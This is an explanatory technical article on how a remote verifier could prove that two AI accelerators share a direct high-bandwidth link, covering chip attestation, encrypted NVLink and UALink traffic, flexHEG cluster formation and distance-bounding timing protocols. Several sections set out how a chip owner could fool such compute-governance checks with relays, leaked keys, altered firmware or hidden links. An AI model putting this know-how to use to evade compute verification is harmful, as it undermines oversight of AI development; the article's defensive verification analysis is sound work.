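# Proving that two AI accelerators share a direct high-bandwidth link

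## What is a direct link between two AI chips, and who needs proof of one?

A direct link between two AI chips is a short, very fast connection over which they exchange data without using the ordinary data-centre network. The chips are accelerators, which are processors built for AI computation, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The best-known direct link is NVLink, which NVIDIA builds into its GPUs. Such a link lets two chips work on one model almost as if they were a single larger chip. Without it, they can still exchange messages through network cards and switches, but more slowly.

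The two arrangements are hard to tell apart remotely, and the difference can matter for AI governance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) calls high-bandwidth communication between accelerators a key requirement for training state-of-the-art systems, and therefore a good place to check compliance with safety rules. One of its open questions is how to attest remotely to the integrity of a fixed group of linked chips.

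### Why one model needs many chips

The first reason is memory. A Rubin GPU, NVIDIA's current generation, has 288 gigabytes, according to NVIDIA's specification table. NVIDIA advertises the same hardware for workloads that include training a model with 10 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At one byte each, the parameters alone fill 10 terabytes, or the memory of 35 such GPUs. Training takes several times more memory, because the training algorithm also stores a gradient for each parameter (the direction in which to adjust it) and usually some running averages. The second reason is time. The advertised workload trains the model on 100 trillion tokens, or word fragments, in one month, which is far beyond any single chip.

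Splitting the work across chips creates traffic between them, and the amount depends on how the work is split. Developers can give each group of chips a full copy of the model and its own share of the data. The groups then average their gradients once per training step. Developers can also split a single layer of the model across several chips. The chips must then swap partial results many times within each step, and each one sits idle until the others' results arrive. Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called "experts", and send each token to only a few of them. Because the experts sit on different GPUs, any GPU may need to send data to any other at any moment. NVIDIA describes this all-to-all traffic as a critical requirement for running DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, at scale.

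Engineers therefore put the parts of a model that exchange the most data on chips with the fastest links between them, and use the network for less frequent exchanges.

### Scale-up links and scale-out networks

A scale-up link, such as NVLink, is the fastest interconnect between accelerators and is usually confined to one server or rack. The slower scale-out network joins servers and racks through network cards, commonly using InfiniBand or Ethernet. The two differ in bandwidth (how much data passes per second), latency (how long the first byte takes to arrive) and reach.

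NVIDIA's current table lists 3 terabytes per second (TB/s) of NVLink bandwidth for each Rubin GPU. That figure counts both directions, so a GPU can send 1.5 TB/s while receiving another 1.5. Many descriptions still give the older figure of 3.6 TB/s, including NVIDIA's own June 2026 datasheet, which marked its numbers as preliminary. Amir (2026) reported the change at the end of October in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. PCWPlus's Hungarian article *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reports that NVLink bandwidth fell from 3.6 to 3 TB/s per GPU and from 260 to 216 TB/s per 72-GPU rack. A cut of one-sixth matters little to most buyers, but if a verifier had set the pass mark of a speed test just below the advertised 3.6 TB/s, every genuine Rubin would have failed.

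The network card is much slower. WWT's *Partner POV Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* gives its speed as 1.6 terabits per second for each GPU. Network engineers count bits in one direction, so this equals 0.2 terabytes per second (TB/s) each way, or 0.4 TB/s both ways combined. NVIDIA's table now lists a slightly higher figure, 0.45 TB/s, for all of a GPU's networking, probably because NVIDIA changed what it counts. Each rack also contains 18 BlueField-4 processors, which handle storage and security traffic at 800 gigabits per second apiece. Adding their bandwidth to that of the network cards gives exactly the new total of 32.4 TB/s per rack.

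| Route out of one Rubin GPU | Each way | Both ways | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink (scale-up) | 1.5 TB/s | 3 TB/s | the 72 GPUs of one rack |
| Network card (scale-out) | 0.2 TB/s | 0.4 TB/s | the whole data centre |
| All networking, as NVIDIA now counts it | 0.225 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s | the whole data centre |

At these peak rates, which real transfers do not quite reach, copying one GPU's full memory to another takes about 0.2 seconds over NVLink and 1.4 seconds through the network card. NVLink's roughly sevenfold speed advantage is enough to affect how engineers lay out a model, but it is not a huge margin for a test that has to distinguish the two routes from outside.

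Latency is harder to determine from public documents. NVIDIA's product page describes NVLink as low-latency but gives no number. NVLink should still have lower latency than a network between racks, because a message between racks has to pass through a network card at each end and often several switches, and every device adds delay.

The number of GPUs that an NVLink switch system can join has grown quickly, from 8 in the Hopper generation to 72 in the next generation, Blackwell, and in Rubin. The scale-out network connects GPUs in different racks. The largest configuration in Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 becomes the backbone of Rubin rack scale AI architecture* uses it to join eight racks into a system of 576 GPUs. NVIDIA's reference design for a 100-megawatt site holds about 40,000 GPUs. Each would have a fast link to 71 others and only a network path to the remaining 39,900 or so.

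### Inside a 72-GPU rack

In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, almost no connections run directly from one GPU to another. The rack has 18 compute trays. Each tray holds two boards that NVIDIA calls Superchips, and each Superchip has two GPUs and one central processor (CPU), so each tray has four GPUs. The compute trays plug into a shared spine, which connects them to switch trays whose chips pass data from any GPU to any other. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* counts nine switch trays.

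NVIDIA uses switches because a Rubin GPU has at most 36 NVLink connections, too few to run a separate wire to each of its 71 neighbours. Even with enough connections, a GPU would have to divide its bandwidth 71 ways, leaving about 0.04 TB/s for each pair, a tenth of what the network card offers. With switches, a GPU can use its full 3 TB/s to communicate with one neighbour and then, a moment later, with a different one.

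Two chips are adjacent when a scale-up link joins them, either directly or through one scale-up switch. In a smaller system such as the Vera Rubin NVL4, a bridge joins four GPUs with no switch between them. In the 72-GPU NVL72 rack, the GPUs connect through switches. All 2,556 pairs in the rack are adjacent, but no GPU in one rack is adjacent to a GPU in the next. The definition includes switched links because one limited to direct wiring would exclude every pair in the NVL72, the machine that most concerns a regulator.

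A drawback of this definition is that it allows a third device, the NVLink switch, in the path between the two chips. Besides forwarding data, the switch can add up numbers from many GPUs as they pass through and send one message to many receivers, so it can read and alter what it carries. A proof of adjacency in a rack with such a switch therefore depends on the switch as well as on the two chips.

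Adjacency can also change from hour to hour. NVIDIA designed the rack to keep running with some of its slots empty, and technicians can replace a switch tray without stopping work. A proof from Monday is therefore weak evidence that two chips are still linked on Tuesday, and a brief gap in a link isn't evidence of cheating.

### Who sends what to whom

A proof of adjacency involves the chips, their owner and an outside verifier. The owner holds the chips, controls their cabling, power and clocks, and may want to deceive. The verifier is the distant party the evidence has to convince, such as a domestic regulator or an auditor. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the verifier is a state checking whether another state keeps an agreement, and the checks must work even against a government determined to hide a violation.

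The verifier normally has no private connection to the chips, so every question and answer crosses the owner's network, where the owner can read, withhold or replace it. The standard defence is attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity, its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) and its settings.

O'Gara and colleagues describe the usual scheme. A security module on the chip creates a pair of matching keys. The private key stays inside the module, and outsiders receive the public key before any measurement. The chip then collects measurements, such as which firmware it has loaded, and signs them with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature is valid and that nobody has altered the measurements since they were signed, but cannot use that key to produce a signature. In practice the manufacturer also vouches for the public key,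 since otherwise the owner could make up a key pair and pass it off as a chip's.

An old statement would also pass this check, so the verifier first sends a challenge, a fresh random number that the chip must include in what it signs. The owner cannot prepare the answer in advance, because nobody knows the number until the verifier generates it.

After a successful exchange, the verifier knows that a chip with a particular key was running particular firmware a short time ago, but not how that chip is connected to others. A GPU in Oslo and a GPU in Osaka can each pass. The firmware could also report which NVLink ports are active, how fast they run and which device is at the far end. NVIDIA has moved in this direction. Its datasheet describes a protected environment that spans all the GPUs and CPUs of a rack and the NVLink fabric between them, with attestation services on top. But a port's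 electronics register only the signal that arrives at the port. If the owner has installed a relay that passes messages on unaltered, the signal can look the same as one from a neighboring chip.

### Two different claims

Proving that a particular fast link exists takes different evidence from proving that no other fast link exists, and many proposals need both.

The claim that two chips share a direct link is about one path between them. An auditor might want proof of it to check a declared cluster. If a developer reports that a training run used 72 chips in a particular rack, the auditor wants to know whether those chips were joined as the report describes. A developer could also want proof to support its own account of how much computation a run involved. A customer who rents a rack by the hour has a commercial reason to check that it is one rack.

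The second claim covers every port on every chip and any equipment that might be attached to them. A regulator who limits cluster size needs proof of this claim, whether the rule fixes which chips may interconnect or caps how many, and so does an auditor who suspects an incomplete report. O'Gara and colleagues warn of selective reporting, in which a developer declares part of a training cluster and conceals the rest. A developer that used eight racks for a run but declared only one could still describe every link inside that rack truthfully.

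Baker and colleagues divide the wider problem of AI verification in the same way. One goal in their framework is to verify that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules, and another is to verify that there are no undeclared uses.

The second claim is harder to prove because cheating means hiding a link instead of faking one. To fake a link, the owner has to make distant chips look close by returning answers sooner, or moving data faster, than the real wiring physically allows. No physical limit stops the owner from hiding a link, because they can simply leave it idle or slow it down during the test.

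Hidden routes can also use ordinary hardware. O'Gara and colleagues point out that data can leave a GPU and reach other chips through PCIe, the general-purpose connection between a GPU and its CPU. They expect this to reduce performance, and by NVIDIA's figures NVLink on a Rubin GPU has roughly twelve times the bandwidth of PCIe. On a Vera Rubin Superchip, however, the connection between the CPU and its two GPUs is far faster than PCIe, with a total bandwidth of 1.8 TB/s, or 0.9 TB/s for each GPU. On paper, this gives the two GPUs a second route to each other, through the CPU, with twice the bandwidth of their network cards. The route is part of the board as NVIDIA sells it, so anyone writing a rule against "any other fast link" would have to decide whether it counts.

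### Three trust cases

The strength of this evidence depends on what the owner has compromised. Suppose the owner claims that two chips, A and B, are adjacent.

In the mildest case, both chips are genuine, with secret keys and the manufacturer's firmware, and the owner can tamper only with their surroundings. The owner can insert relays, lengthen cables, reroute traffic over the scale-out network, and interfere with power and clocks, but cannot make either chip sign a false measurement on command. Chip A can send chip B a challenge, time the reply and report the result, and B can do the same to A. The verifier still has to consider whether the owner has arranged the surroundings so that a correct measurement is misleading.

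The problem is worse when the owner controls one chip's key or firmware, say B's. A still measures correctly, but the verifier can't be sure what A is measuring. If the owner has extracted B's key, a cheap device on the end of A's cable can answer challenges in B's name while the real B works in another building. A's timing then shows only that something with B's key is nearby, not that B is. One compromised chip can also be enough to defeat a scheme for proving that no other link exists. O'Gara and colleagues describe an attack in which a few compromised devices bridge clusters that are supposed to be separate and carry averaged gradients between them. The owner would need to tamper with only a handful of chips and could leave the thousands of others intact.

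When the owner controls the keys or firmware of both chips, no message from the chips can prove that they share a direct link. The verifier has only signed statements and the times at which they arrive. With both private keys, the owner can write a small program that plays both chips, A and B. The program makes up A's challenge, B's reply and a travel time of a few nanoseconds, then signs each part with the right key. The result is identical to the transcript that two adjacent chips would have produced, so no analysis can tell the two transcripts apart. Altered firmware has the same effect even if the keys never leave the chips, because it can make each chip sign whatever the owner likes. The verifier's own clock is little use as a check, because the round trip to the data centre takes milliseconds and its ordinary variation hides a difference of nanoseconds between two chips.

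As a partial exception, the verifier could set a task so demanding that only a machine with fast internal links could finish it in an hour. A correct answer within the hour would show that the owner has such a machine somewhere, but not that A and B are part of it.

Beyond that, the evidence has to come from something other than the chips. Baker and colleagues describe several such sources: network-cable taps that both sides have vetted, sensors that record power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They regard these as largely independent of the chips' built-in security features, which matters because those features face what they call severe security challenges, including untrusted suppliers. If a state designs and manufactures its own accelerators, a foreign verifier would need this outside evidence from the start, because the state could have copied every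 key when the chips were made and the verifier could not rule this out.

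## What do encrypted and authenticated links prove?

Attestation covers one chip at a time, while an encrypted link ties two identified chips to a stream of messages between them. The link's protocols establish who is sending, and any stronger test of adjacency has to start from there. However good the encryption is, they do not prove that the chips are directly connected. Chip B can prove its identity to chip A over A's fast link without being at the other end of A's cable.

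### How two devices secure a link

At the factory, the manufacturer issues each chip a certificate, a signed statement that the chip's public key belongs to a genuine device. Certificates usually form a chain, in which a well-guarded root key signs the certificate for a second key, and the second key signs the certificates for individual chips. Much of NVIDIA's design is secret, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how it works in the H100, a Hopper-generation GPU. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into fuses on the silicon, where only one security processor can read it. The chip signs its reports with a second key, the attestation key, which derives from identities embedded in the chip.

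When chip A opens a link to chip B, B sends its certificate chain and A checks its signatures. A then sends a challenge, and B signs the challenge with its private key. If the signature matches the public key in the certificate, whoever answered holds B's private key.

The two chips also need a shared secret, because signing every packet would be far too slow. The standard method is a Diffie–Hellman exchange. A picks a secret number a and B picks a secret number b, and they send each other gᵃ and gᵇ, where the base g is public. The arithmetic uses a number system where powers are easy to compute and very hard to undo. A raises B's message to the power a, B raises A's to the power b, and both get gᵃᵇ. An eavesdropper who records both messages has no practical way to compute gᵃᵇ. B signs its half of the exchange so that an impostor in the middle cannot swap in a different number.

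From then on, the chips encrypt each packet and attach a short tag to it. The usual algorithm, AES-GCM, uses the shared key and a counter to generate a stream of random-looking bits, combines that stream with the data, and computes the tag from the key and the encrypted result. The receiver computes the tag again and rejects the packet if the two differ. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that the receiver uses its own counter instead of one supplied by the sender. A packet recorded and replayed later would fail the check because the receiver's counter would have changed.

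Separate open standards cover these stages. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) handles certificates, challenges, signed measurements and key agreement. For example, according to NVIDIA's documentation for the switch trays in its GB200 racks, the verifier fetches the certificate chain, then sends a 256-bit random number and requests all measurements. A security chip beside each NVLink switch returns signed hashes (digital fingerprints) of the switch's firmware. If the verifier sends no random number, the tray's management controller generates one. This is harmless when engineers check their own equipment, but an outside verifier gets no proof that the answer is fresh, because the owner runs the controller.

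PCIe's encryption standard is IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption), an optional feature that dates from late 2021. It is meant to protect against skilled attackers with sophisticated tools and direct access to the machine, according to Synopsys' *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*. IDE hides the contents of packets, detects changes and blocks replays, but authentication and key management happen elsewhere, as Synopsys notes in an overview of the related CXL standard. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) combines IDE with authentication and key management. It lets a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the machine's operator cannot read, admit a GPU to its protected zone and exchange data with it directly.

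UALink is an open scale-up link that competes with NVLink. The goals in the UALink Consortium's *UALink 1.0 White Paper* (2025) include end-to-end encryption and authentication for up to about a thousand endpoints, with cables shorter than 4 metres and round trips under a microsecond. UALink's developers first left security to higher layers of software and added a component called UALinkSec only in later drafts (Synopsys, *Securing UALink*). The white paper describes the adversary as someone who may have placed a device on the link to snoop or tamper (quoted in GIXtools, *UALink releases inaugural GPU interconnect specification*).

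Encryption is mandatory in UALinkSec but authentication is optional, according to Synopsys, which sells a UALinkSec module. (Tom's Hardware's *UALink has Nvidia's NVLink in the crosshairs* describes all the traffic as authenticated, which is true only where the operator uses the option.) Authentication here means the tag on each packet. Without the tag, an attacker who flips one bit of an AES-GCM ciphertext flips the same bit of the data, and the receiver cannot detect the change. The receiver also has no evidence of who sent the packet, because any string of bits decrypts to something. A verifier who relied on UALink would therefore have to require authentication.

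### What NVIDIA encrypts in each generation

A single Hopper GPU can encrypt its traffic with the CPU. To use eight GPUs together, a customer has to choose a different mode, Protected PCIe, which assigns eight GPUs and four NVLink switches to one confidential virtual machine. This mode still encrypts traffic with the CPU, but NVIDIA left NVLink traffic unencrypted to improve performance. The mode therefore offers no cryptographic evidence of which device sent what over NVLink.

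Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware at or near the link's full speed, according to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a mode in which up to eight Blackwell GPUs share one confidential virtual machine and encrypt their NVLink traffic. Software support came after the hardware, and in release notes from the same month, August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) still allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine on Blackwell. A user in the forum thread later confirmed that eight-GPU systems worked with a newer driver.

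Vera Rubin extends the protection to the whole rack. StorageReview describes the NVL72 as the first rack-scale platform with confidential computing throughout, including encryption on every bus and across the NVLink domain. NVIDIA also added SPDM attestation to the NVLink 6 switch chip, according to its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. The rack is already in production, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and IBM Cloud among the providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing. A regulator writing rules for new racks can now reasonably ask for encrypted scale-up links, which would have been unrealistic with the hardware of two generations ago.

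NVIDIA built all of this to protect a customer from the operator of a machine. In adjacency verification, the owner may be both customer and operator, and the party who needs protection is a remote third party. Gu and colleagues found that on the H100, the driver in the virtual machine negotiates a master secret with the GPU, and all the keys for traffic between them derive from it. An owner who controls the software in that virtual machine can therefore obtain the keys and write packets that pass as the GPU's. The verifier can prevent this only by also checking which software runs there.

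### What an attestation report contains

NVIDIA publishes the full list of results, or "claims", that its software produces after checking a device's signed evidence. The table below summarises the current lists for GPUs and NVSwitches, from NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* and *nvSwitch Claims*.

| Fact about the GPU or switch | Included? |
|---|---|
| Hardware model and unique identity | Yes |
| Firmware version, and whether measurements match the reference values | Yes |
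| The random number used as a challenge | Yes |
| Secure boot and debug settings | Yes |
| Whether the device's certificate has expired or lost its validity | Yes |
| Identifiers of the interfaces between GPUs and switches | Optional |
| Link speed and number of working lanes | No |
| Cable length, or other devices on the path | No |
| Delay | No |
| Physical location | No |

Of the items in the list, the optional identifiers come closest to evidence of wiring. A GPU can list its interfaces to switches, and a switch can list its interfaces to GPUs. In a Hopper system with eight GPUs and four switches, the two sets of lists should describe the same 32 GPU–switch pairs. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes a verification tool that attests the GPUs and then the switches, and finally runs a "topology check" on how they connect, presumably by comparing these lists.

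NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows the tool passing a machine at every stage, including topology. This could reassure a tenant somewhat, but an outside verifier should not accept the printed result, because the tool runs on the owner's machine, generates its own random numbers and can load evidence from a file. The verifier would have to choose the random numbers, collect the signed evidence and compare the lists independently.

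Even then, the lists may prove less than they seem to. NVIDIA's pages do not explain how a GPU learns the identifier of the switch at the other end. If the identifier arrives over NVLink itself, then on Hopper it arrives unencrypted, and equipment on the cable could relay the identifier of a switch in another room or send a fake one. In a June 2026 conference talk about rack-scale attestation, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) said that one open challenge is how to bind separate components into one trusted system "to prevent relay and substitution attacks".

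### A protocol that admits only approved chips

Encryption can also control which chips communicate. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose flexHEG, which adds to an accelerator an auditable "guarantee processor" that monitors its work and a secure enclosure that shows or responds to tampering. In their most robust design, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor's hardware, so the accelerator cannot communicate without it.

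Their protocol for "encrypted cluster formation" works as follows:

1. The developer declares which devices will send data to which others, with a unique ID for each.
2. The guarantee processor on each device reads this plan and lists the devices it has to send to.
3. It obtains their public keys, either from an outside governance system that approves the connections or from a table stored locally.
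4. It generates a random session key for its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. Each recipient decrypts the key and can check that the sender has approval.
7. The recipient loads the key into the hardware that decrypts incoming data.

If the protocol uses the governance system, an outside body learns the plan for every cluster before the work begins and can set limits on bandwidth or time. A chip left out of the plan receives only ciphertext. The protocol could therefore help enforce limits on cluster size as well as authenticate messages.

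Each device uses one session key for everything it sends, because AI workloads often send the same data to many chips. A group of 72 chips then needs 72 keys, whereas a separate key for every pair would take 2,556. Petrie and Aarne point out that every recipient of device A's data holds A's session key, so one compromised recipient could forge messages from A. As a partial remedy, A could periodically use its private key to sign a fingerprint of what it has sent. A separate key for each pair would be better for proving that A and B are adjacent, because with a shared key, B's evidence shows only that a packet came from some device in the group that holds A's session key.

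Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3% of the chip's computing power. They assume roughly 50 operations per byte for encryption and another 25 for authentication. NVLink on the H100 carries 900 billion bytes per second in total, so the work comes to 67.5 trillion operations per second, and the H100 can perform 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second. By the same method, encrypting the much heavier traffic between the chip and its memory would take about 11%. They acknowledge that the comparison is rough, and the H100's quoted speed is for matrix multiplication, which is quite unlike encryption. Still, the estimate suggested that computing overhead would not rule out encrypted links, and Blackwell's dedicated hardware has since confirmed this.

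For devices too slow to authenticate every block of data, Petrie and Aarne suggest checking a random sample. The sender and receiver privately share a key and a random seed, and the seed determines which blocks carry a genuine tag. The other blocks carry a dummy tag, so an attacker cannot tell which tags are genuine. The receiver checks only some of the genuine tags, which also stops an attacker from using a spare device to learn in advance which changes go unnoticed.

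The chance of catching a forger depends on how many blocks they alter. Suppose, for illustration, that one block in 100 has a genuine tag and the receiver checks half of those. Each altered block then has a 0.5% chance of being detected. Someone who alters one block will almost certainly escape detection, but someone who alters 1,000 has less than a 1% chance of doing so, since 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.007. The data also travels unencrypted, and Petrie and Aarne warn that partial checking makes the security of the whole system much harder to reason about. Even tagging and checking every block would not detect a relay that alters nothing.

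### Why a relay passes every check

Suppose that chips A and B are genuine and uncompromised, but stand in different buildings, and that their owner claims they share a rack. The owner installs a relay that carries messages between them unchanged. SPDM, AES-GCM and flexHEG's cluster formation cannot expose it. The argument has three premises:

1. A chip accepts or rejects a message by a calculation on the message's bits, the chip's keys and its stored state, such as a packet counter.
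2. A relay can deliver the same bits in the same order, and needs no keys to do so.
3. The verifier's evidence consists of what the chips sign on the basis of the messages they accepted.

The first two premises imply that A accepts a relayed message from B whenever it would have accepted that message over a direct cable. The third implies that the verifier then receives the same evidence in both cases. Longer keys or a better cipher would not help, because the relay does not attack the cipher. A valid signature proves that the holder of B's key produced it, and a valid packet proves that a holder of the session key produced it. Neither contains information about the equipment between A and B.

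Ordinary internet security depends on the same property. A browser that connects to a bank checks the bank's certificate, and the check works regardless of how many routers are in between. Hardware designers use this property too. Nertney and Mandakolathur advise that a PCIe switch between a CPU and a GPU should support "IDE flow through" so that protected packets can cross it. The definition of adjacency used here allows one scale-up switch in the path, but an encrypted packet remains valid however many switches it crosses.

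To defeat the relay, a protocol has to break one of the premises. The first fails if the chip also checks when a message arrived, as timing tests do. The second fails if the receiver can recognise the physical signal, which a relay would have to regenerate. Current protected modes were not built for such measurements. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA lists its sample program for measuring bandwidth and latency between GPUs among those it expects to fail in Hopper's multi-GPU mode.

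### Keys that never leave the fast port

A chip designer could narrow the gap by tying the keys to the scale-up port. The NVLink port on each GPU would generate its session keys in its own hardware, never reveal them to firmware or software, and use them only for packets that leave through that port. A signature from the attestation key would certify this arrangement. A valid packet would then prove that it had left B's NVLink port.

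This would prevent some easy ways to cheat. An owner could no longer have B answer through its network card, or take the session key from a driver and let an ordinary server answer in B's place. The owner would need equipment that handles NVLink's electrical signals at both ends, which is much harder to build than a program that forwards network packets.

A relay at that level still works because it also needs no keys. It receives the signal, recovers the bits and sends them on as a new signal. Retimers (small chips that clean up a signal on a long cable or circuit board) normally do this. If the owner joins two such devices with enough optical fibre to carry NVLink's full bandwidth, A and B have a fast link between buildings, so the claim about their bandwidth is true even though the claim about their distance is false.

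A cheaper relay could send the packets over the scale-out network, but while they were in transit it would have to handle the control messages that each port constantly exchanges. In UALink, for example, the receiver signals how much data it has room for and which damaged packets need resending. The UALink white paper lists requests, read responses and write responses as encrypted and authenticated. It does not list control messages, so a relay could probably answer them locally and forward only the protected packets to the other building. The network would be too slow for NVLink at full load, but an authentication exchange is only a few kilobytes.

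Port-bound keys would be most useful combined with a measurement. If a verifier times the replies or counts the data that passes, these keys show that it measured B's fast port and not a stand-in with a copy of B's session key.

In a 72-GPU rack, the switch complicates the design. If the encryption runs from GPU to GPU, the switch cannot add up numbers as they pass through, because it cannot read them. Petrie and Aarne conclude that switches doing such work would need to become flexHEG nodes with their own keys. If encryption instead ends at the switch and starts again on the other side, proving that A and B are adjacent requires attestation of the switch and proof of each GPU's link to it, because the owner could put a relay on either link.

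### What a leaked attestation key would break

The discussion so far has assumed that each chip's private keys are secret. An owner who obtains B's attestation key can answer any challenge with any validly signed report. The report can list approved firmware, disabled debugging and whichever switch interfaces the owner chooses. The port-bound scheme also fails, because the owner can use the leaked key to vouch for a "port" that exists only in software.

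If B's key has leaked, encrypting the link would not keep out an impostor at the other end of A's cable, because the impostor can use that key to complete a new key exchange in B's name. If the leaked key belongs to a switch, the owner can forge the switch's side of the evidence for every GPU that the switch supposedly serves.

With Diffie–Hellman, the chips generate new secret numbers for each session and can then discard them, so a signing key that leaks later does not decrypt recorded traffic. The flexHEG protocol protects past traffic less well, because each sender encrypts its session key with the recipient's public key. Anyone who recorded that message and later obtained the matching private key could recover the session key and decrypt everything the sender transmitted in that session.

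If each chip has its own keys, a leak from one chip does not reveal the keys of others. A leak of the manufacturer's certificate-signing key would be much worse, because anyone who obtained it could issue valid certificates for any number of fictitious chips.

NVIDIA does not promise that a chip's secrets are safe from every owner. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats that confidential computing is meant to resist. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip package to probe its internal connections. This limit is sensible for a cloud customer worried about a dishonest technician, but it is less reassuring when the owner is a government with its own laboratories and years of undisturbed access to the chips.

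The manufacturer can revoke the certificate of a chip whose key has leaked, and NVIDIA's verification software checks for this. But someone first has to discover the leak, and an owner who has secretly copied a key has good reason not to report it. Even after revocation, the verifier cannot tell from the signatures which of the older, correctly signed reports the chip produced.

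## How can a reply's travel time show that two chips are close?

Distance bounding uses the time a device takes to reply to set an upper limit on how far away it is. One device sends a challenge, the other answers, and the first measures the round-trip time. Since no signal travels faster than light, an answer that arrives within a given time must have come from within a given distance. A relay that copies every bit between two chips can satisfy any encryption protocol, but the copying and the extra cable add a delay that a chip with a good enough timer can detect.

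*Distance-bounding facing both mafia and distance frauds* (Trujillo-Rasua, Martin and Avoine, 2014) traces the relay problem to a puzzle that Conway posed in 1976. A little girl plays postal chess against two grandmasters and passes each one's moves to the other, so she either wins one of the games or draws both. In 1987 Desmedt, Bengio and Goutier pointed out that an impostor could use the same trick against the Fiat–Shamir protocol, a cryptographic way of proving one's identity. Brands and Chaum proposed distance bounding as a remedy in the early 1990s. They intended it for wired systems, according to *Low-Power Distance Bounding* (Ranganathan, Danev and Capkun, 2014), but most later designs are for radio devices such as contactless cards.

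### The Brands–Chaum and Hancke–Kuhn protocols

A chip needs far longer to compute a signature than a signal needs to cross a rack. Brands and Chaum therefore kept the signature out of the timed part, in which the devices exchange only single bits. If chip A wants to check that chip B is close, their protocol works as follows:

1. B chooses n secret random bits, m₁ to mₙ, and sends A a commitment, a value that fixes the bits without revealing them.
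2. In round i, A starts a timer and sends a random bit aᵢ.
3. B replies at once with bᵢ = aᵢ ⊕ mᵢ, which is mᵢ itself if aᵢ is 0 and the opposite bit if aᵢ is 1.
4. A stops the timer.
5. After n rounds, B reveals its secret bits and signs the list of challenges it received and replies it sent.
6. A checks the signature, the commitment and every round-trip time.

Suppose B is far away and a relay sits next to A. If the relay waits for B's answer, its reply will reach A too late. It could instead reply with a random bit, which is right half the time. Or it could send B a guessed challenge in advance and keep B's answer ready, but whenever the guess is wrong, B's signed list will contain a challenge that A never sent. Either way, the relay passes a round with probability 1/2 and n rounds with probability (1/2)ⁿ, which is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ for n = 64.

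Hancke and Kuhn published a lighter protocol in 2005. It has no final signature, but A and B must share a secret key, as two chips with an encrypted link already do. The steps below follow the description that Jangid, Engelmann and Lin (2026), in *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols*, give:

1. A and B send each other fresh random numbers.
2. Each chip feeds both numbers and the shared key into a function that outputs 2n random-looking bits, and splits these into two lists of n bits.
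3. In round i, A starts a timer and sends a random bit.
4. B replies with the i-th bit of the first list if the challenge is 0, and of the second list if it is 1.
5. A stops the timer and compares the reply with its own copy of the lists.

Without a signature, guessing challenges in advance is less risky for the relay. It can run all n rounds with B beforehand, using its own challenges. On average, half of these match the ones A later sends, so the relay already has the right replies. In the other rounds it has a bit from the wrong list and must guess, which works half the time. Its chance of passing is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4 per round and (3/4)ⁿ over n rounds. For n = 64, this is about one in 100 million.

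Designers have tried to close the gap between the two figures. Trujillo-Rasua and colleagues make each reply depend on all the earlier challenges as well as the current one, which lowers the relay's chances without adding a signature. One bit corrupted by noise can then spoil the rounds after it, so their protocol includes a way to detect when this has happened. On a fast wire, it is simpler to run more rounds. Hancke–Kuhn with 155 rounds is as hard to guess as Brands–Chaum with 64.

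### From nanoseconds to metres

A converts its measurement into a distance with the formula

d = v(t − t_proc)/2

where t is the round-trip time, t_proc is the time B takes to process the challenge, and v is the speed of the signal. The division by two is there because the signal covers the distance twice. Radio waves travel about 30 centimetres per nanosecond, and signals in a copper cable or optical fibre about 20, so each metre of cable takes 5 nanoseconds (ns). If A measures 120 ns and B takes 100 ns to reply, B is 2 metres away along the cable.

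The result is only as accurate as the value used for t_proc. If B actually takes 60 ns to reply, the same measurement of 120 ns is consistent with a distance of 6 metres. The owner could use any time that A cannot account for to relay the signal over a longer distance. An unexplained 100 ns allows for 10 metres of cable each way, and a microsecond (µs, 1,000 ns) allows for 100 metres. The owner could also relay the signal by radio or laser, so a cautious verifier would use the speed of light in air, at which a microsecond allows for 150 metres each way. Methods that locate a chip by timing messages over the internet work in milliseconds, each of which allows for 100 kilometres of fibre each way.

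Two metres of cable, a plausible length inside a rack, add only 20 ns to a round trip. Whether A can detect a change that small depends on how long the rest of the round trip takes and how much that time varies.

### Measured round trips

Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026), in *Every μs Matters*, sent a single value from one GPU to another and back in a rack of NVIDIA's GB200 systems, whose Blackwell GPUs are connected through NVLink switches. They split the round trip into two writes to the other GPU's memory, at 0.792 µs each, and two trips to a GPU's own cache, at 0.306 µs each. The total is about 2.2 µs, of which 2 metres of cable would account for less than 1%.

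In *GPU-Initiated Communication* (2026), Baydamirli, Ismayilov and colleagues timed 8-byte requests and replies between GPUs in different servers over InfiniBand, using several communication libraries and their own stripped-down software. *Quantum Data Processing Unit for Neutral-Atom Quantum Computers* (2026) gives round-trip times over Ethernet for 128-byte messages that a programmable chip sent to an NVIDIA desktop computer, which returned them through either its CPU or its GPU.

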